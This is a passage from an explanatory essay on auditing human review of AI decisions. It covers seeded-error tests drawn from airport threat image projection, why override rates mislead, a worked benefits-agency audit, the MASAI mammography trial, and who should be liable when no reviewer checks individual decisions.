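If most missed errors fall in the second row, reviewers know enough but defer too readily. If reviewers and the system usually make the same mistakes, reviewers need more information or skill, and encouraging them to trust themselves won't help.

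For estimates, an organisation can measure how far the system moved the reviewer:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI's estimate of 60 per cent and settles on 50, they have moved halfway to the AI's figure and given its advice a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used a measure of this kind with pathology experts and found an average weight of 0.51. The weight doesn't show whether the experts were right to move. If the true figure was 60 per cent, the pathologist in the example should have moved further.

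Asking reviewers for a first judgement before they see the system's output takes time and may change how they work, so an organisation might do it only for a random sample of cases. Finding out the right answer is often harder. Sometimes it becomes clear later, as when a missed cancer causes symptoms. When it doesn't, experts who see neither the system's output nor the reviewer's decision can decide the case again.

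To find out whether review improves accuracy, an organisation needs to check only the cases where the reviewer overrode the system, because the other decisions stay the same. If false positives and false negatives matter equally, review helps when more than half of the overrides are right. But checking the overrides does not reveal how many of the system's errors the reviewer approved.

An organisation can also let the system's decision stand in a random group of cases and compare the results with those of reviewed cases. This captures effects that the other methods miss, such as delays, or what a reviewer learned by phoning a claimant. But small differences take many cases to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to about 94 per cent, the organisation would need to know the right answer for roughly 8,000 cases in each group. In some settings, leaving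 any case unreviewed would be illegal or too risky.

### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate is the easiest number to collect, because it requires no right answers. For that reason it can't show whether review works. Suppose two reviewers check the same system, which is right 95 per cent of the time:

| | Catch rate | False-override rate | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Change in accuracy |
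|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 40% | 3% | About 48 | −0.85 points |
| Second reviewer | 95% | 0.1% | About 48 | +4.7 points |

Their override rates are almost identical, but one makes the decisions worse and the other removes nearly all the errors. A very low rate is just as ambiguous, because even a careful reviewer rarely overrides an excellent system.

A target for overrides would make the override rate even less useful, because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, since the system, the cases or the reviewers may have changed.

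### Fake bombs in airport scanners

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have tested security officers in a similar way for decades. Their software adds X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described early plans for American airports, where staff would collect each officer's responses every three months.

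The largest test of the method described here comes from one European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats that 728 officers saw over four years. The target was to show a fake threat in 2.9 per cent of bags. An officer who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was fake. If it was, the officer had to inspect the bag again with the fake threat removed.

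An officer's score partly reflects luck, because some fake threats are easier than others. Buser and colleagues therefore calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between officers that reflects real differences in skill. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Scores based on about 100 fake threats per officer had a reliability of 0.7 while the test was still hard enough. Doubling the number of fake threats would raise reliability to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. A reviewer's score on ten seeded errors mostly reflects luck, so it is too unreliable to justify discipline.

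In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and officers with higher scores also found more of these. But officers detected a larger share of fake threats than of real ones, so a score of 90 per cent does not mean an officer would find 90 per cent of real bombs.

Some fake threats are unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 images and judged that about a third had a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws seem to matter only a little. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated that officers, who missed 11.7 per cent of the images, would have missed 12.8 per cent if no threats had been badly aligned with the rest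 of the bag.

Familiarity with the test items can also inflate scores. Officers at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied detected more fake threats over the years, either because they became more skilled or because they had seen the same images before. An organisation should therefore keep replacing its seeded errors.

The airport's data lacked a usable false-alarm rate, which was a more serious gap. The system counted rejected bags, but officers reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. An officer who rejected every bag would detect every fake bomb. An audit of AI decisions needs to measure how often reviewers override correct decisions as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

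### A worked audit

Suppose a benefits agency uses a system that is right 95 per cent of the time. The agency takes 200 old cases in which an appeal exposed a mistake, changes the names and dates, and puts them into its reviewers' queues. It also has experts identify 1,000 correct recommendations. Reviewers catch 80 of the 200 seeded errors and override 30 of the 1,000 correct recommendations, so their catch rate is 40 per cent and their false-override rate is 3 per cent.

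The agency could have them review everything or only the fifth of cases about which the system is least certain. In that fifth, the system is right 80 per cent of the time. For every 1,000 cases it handles:

| | Review everything | Review the least certain fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 200 |
| System's errors among them | 50 | 40 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 16 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 28.5 | 4.8 |
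| Net change | −8.5 | +11.2 |
| Final accuracy | 94.15% | 96.12% |

Reviewing every decision lowers accuracy by 0.85 percentage points. Reviewing only the least certain fifth raises it by about 1.1 points with a fifth of the work, if reviewers still catch errors and spoil right decisions at the same rates. They catch four fewer errors than when they review everything, but spoil about 24 fewer right decisions.

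The rates may differ for uncertain cases, because cases that are hard for the system may be hard for people too. If the catch rate in the uncertain fifth is 30 per cent and the false-override rate is 6 per cent, the gain shrinks to 0.24 points. If the catch rate falls to 20 per cent, review makes decisions slightly worse even in this group. The agency should place some of its seeded errors among the uncertain cases and calculate separate rates for them.

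Reviewers may also catch seeded errors more easily than real ones, as airport officers do. Mistakes exposed on appeal are probably easier to spot than mistakes nobody noticed. With a false-override rate of 3 per cent, reviewing the uncertain fifth still helps if reviewers catch more than 12 per cent of its real errors. Reviewing everything would require a catch rate of 57 per cent.

With these sample sizes, the effect of reviewing everything could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.2. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-override rate, because it applies to 950 cases in every 1,000. Checking 4,000 correct decisions instead of 1,000 would narrow the range to a loss of about 0.2 to 1.5 points, while adding another 600 seeded errors would hardly narrow it.

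To protect claimants from the test, the agency should use fictional or closed cases and remove them before anyone makes a payment. It should also limit their number, because people catch more errors when errors are common. Adding 200 seeded errors to 4,000 real cases would raise the error rate from 5 to about 9.5 per cent, which might make reviewers look more alert than they usually are. Spreading them over 20,000 cases would raise it only to about 6 per cent.

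Few of these precautions justify skipping the test. In *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), the adviser Mark Neely argues for seeding errors because "A review step that nobody has tested is a signature".

### Sending readers where the risk is

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI tested a similar way of allocating reviewers in real care. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and the usual two read those that scored 10. Radiologists also used the software to help detect cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this approach reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent.

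*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
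| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, and the upper end is just within the 20 per cent increase that the researchers had set as their limit. The trial therefore shows that the new arrangement was not much worse by this measure. It also shows that the arrangement found a larger share of cancers without more false alarms.

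The trial is strong evidence that an organisation can reduce review and still improve results. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the allocation of readers, because the software also helped the radiologists find cancers. The trial also had no group that the software screened alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist was necessary.

Norwegian breast-screening data give a reason to keep a human reader for scans that don't get the AI's highest score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the software version used in the MASAI trial gave its highest score to 87.1 per cent of cancers found at screening, but to only 45 per cent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the scan, but a rule that sent only the highest-scoring scans to a person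 would still have left some detectable cancers without a human reader.

### How good is the evidence for other remedies?

The most popular remedy is to make reviewers judge the case before they see the system's output. This did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment, although Schlicker and colleagues think it may help people keep their skills. An independent judgement seems more useful when the reviewer can't abandon it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI flagged the scan strongly enough, it went to a consensus meeting. The study found this better than conventional reading. Berger and colleagues' procedure, which sends disagreements to a second person, had a similar advantage.

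Support for showing reviewers an AI's uncertainty is mixed. Schlicker and colleagues recommend it but didn't test it, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people an AI's confidence. There is better evidence for using risk or uncertainty scores to decide who reviews a case, at least where the scores are informative, as in mammography. Shi and colleagues found in experiments with language models that such scores aren't always informative.

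The evidence for workload limits is indirect. People can't find mistakes in files they have no time to open, but that doesn't show how many files a day are too many. An agency could find out by randomly assigning reviewers 50, 100 or 200 files a day and comparing what share of planted errors they catch. If reviewers catch 60 per cent at 50 files and 20 per cent at 200, managers can see how many more errors get through at the faster pace.

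Some kinds of control require the authority to stop the system, though the effect of that authority on outcomes is hard to test. Dennstädt and colleagues recommend that hospital staff have the authority and the technical means to deactivate an AI. But someone has to notice the fault first, and most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not. An agency could therefore set a trigger in advance, such as stopping the system if a weekly check finds an error rate above 8 per cent, so that nobody has to risk a reputation for overreacting.

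The case for protecting reviewers who override the system rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when a recommendation shielded them from blame, which suggests that blame affects whether reviewers override. An employer can reduce this effect by treating a wrong approval as seriously as a wrong override, and by judging reviewers on many cases instead of one scandal. It should then check whether the additional overrides are right.

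Monitoring patterns across cases can reveal failures that no individual reviewer could see. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. A doctor who sees ten cases a week can expect errors to rise from one every two weeks to one a week, which she could easily put down to chance. A hospital that checks 400 random cases a week would find about 40 errors instead of 20, far more than chance would usually produce. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and providers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such changes.

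Ordinary incident reports are a poor substitute for this monitoring. Legal scholar Nicholson Price observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) that medical AI errors often go unnoticed. A specific injury may lead to a report, but the usual reporting system doesn't capture problems such as worse performance for one group of patients.

### Designing review before the system goes live

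*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines, offers a framework for combining these measures. It measures oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, and divides the work into three layers. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects individual results, a developer watches for declining performance and retrains the model, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Each can pass problems to the others.

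The framework also separates the reasons why oversight fails. To notice a problem, a reviewer must have the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. To fix the problem, she must be able to act and have a suitable action available. The benefits agency can use these distinctions to examine the 120 seeded errors that its reviewers missed. If 70 of them depended on a letter that the screen didn't display, training wouldn't help reviewers catch those errors, whereas a new screen wouldn't help if reviewers had opened the letter and misread it.

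The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down who did what showed that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. These exercises suggest that the template can expose gaps in a plan. They don't show that organisations using it prevent more harm, so an organisation would still need to plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and track outcomes.

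Ben Green proposes that an institution should justify an algorithm and its human review before using either, which would require this testing to happen before deployment. An agency could run the system on incoming cases for three months without letting it affect anyone, while some reviewers assess its recommendations as a trial. It would then publish how often they caught the system's errors and how often they wrongly overrode it, along with its reasons for using the system. The public could reject the plan before the agency signed a long contract or dismissed the staff who did the work by hand.

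The agency would have to repeat the audit, because a good result before launch can become outdated as the system, the cases and the reviewers change. Green's requirement also needs a standard for failure. If reviewing everything lowers accuracy by 0.85 points, the agency should have to change the review, withdraw the system or explain what else the review achieves.

### When to take the reviewer out

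Sometimes the best change is to stop reviewing individual decisions. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that doctors are poorly prepared for the oversight that current rules leave to them. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants doctors to have clear, limited roles in the short term. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate some AI systems as independent tools that can work with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to spot-check random samples of the systems' results.

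Price's strongest point is about places without specialists. In an interview with Michigan Law, he says that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's job loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer. Suppose 1,000 people in a remote district need an eye test and 50 of them have a treatable disease. A visiting specialist with time to check 200 people would find about 10 of the 50, while software that tests everyone and detects 90 per cent of cases would find 45. Requiring the specialist's approval would leave about 35 more people undiagnosed, even if she is more accurate than the software.

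The software would also send some healthy people for treatment or further tests, and the district needs somewhere to send them. But the right comparison is with the care these people would otherwise get, which for most of them is no test.

Spot checks can also miss rare mistakes. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 300 will contain none about 74 per cent of the time. An organisation needs a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. If its checkers recognise only 40 per cent of the mistakes they see, it needs about 7,500 for the same chance of finding one. For rare dangers, it should therefore add targeted checks for the most harmful kinds of error.

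In the worked audit, the argument for removing reviewers is strongest for the 800 cases, four-fifths of the total, where the system is more certain. Reviewers would correct 4 errors in these cases and spoil about 24 right decisions. The agency should still keep them if the good done by correcting one of those errors is more than about six times the harm done by spoiling a right decision, before counting the cost of reviewers' time. That might be true of a wrong refusal that leaves a family without food.

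Removing the reviewer makes sense when realistic tests show that she does more harm than good, and better information, more time or a narrower set of cases would not change that. The decision under review should also require no judgement about mercy or competing values that the organisation could not settle in advance. People still need a way to appeal to someone who can change the result, and the organisation needs random checks and the power to stop the system. If it can't provide those safeguards, it should not remove even a poor reviewer, and it may have to give up the system.

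In the EU, an organisation that removes its reviewer may also need one of Article 22's exceptions. That is a reason to be open about automation, because someone who knows that software made the decision can use the rights that a nominal reviewer would have obscured.

### Who should be liable without a reviewer

When nobody reviews individual decisions, liability should fall on the organisations that control how the system works. A Lancet article quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* proposes moving responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy AI tools. The deployer chooses where to use the system, sets its threshold and decides how much to monitor it. The provider controls the design and knows, or should know, how well the system performed in testing.

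How the provider and the hospital should divide the cost of harm depends on what went wrong. The Regulatory Review recounts one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others. It had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. If the provider sold it elsewhere without testing it, the provider should pay for the harm. If the provider told a hospital to test it on local patients first and the hospital didn't, the hospital should bear much of the cost.

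That division would be unfair to a small hospital that can't run such a test. Price notes that many lack the expertise, infrastructure and staff. A provider that knowingly sells to such a hospital puts it in the position of a reviewer who must approve files she can't open. The provider should either do the local testing itself or accept liability for failures the test would have revealed.

Patients shouldn't have to work out which company was at fault before anyone compensates them. A simple rule would make the deployer pay first and let it recover money from the provider if the software was defective. The deployer has a relationship with the patient and usually holds the records.

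Employees who do spot checks, like reviewers, need protection from misplaced blame. Someone who examines 1 per cent of decisions can answer for how carefully she examined them, but not for mistakes in the other 99 per cent, which she had no chance to stop.
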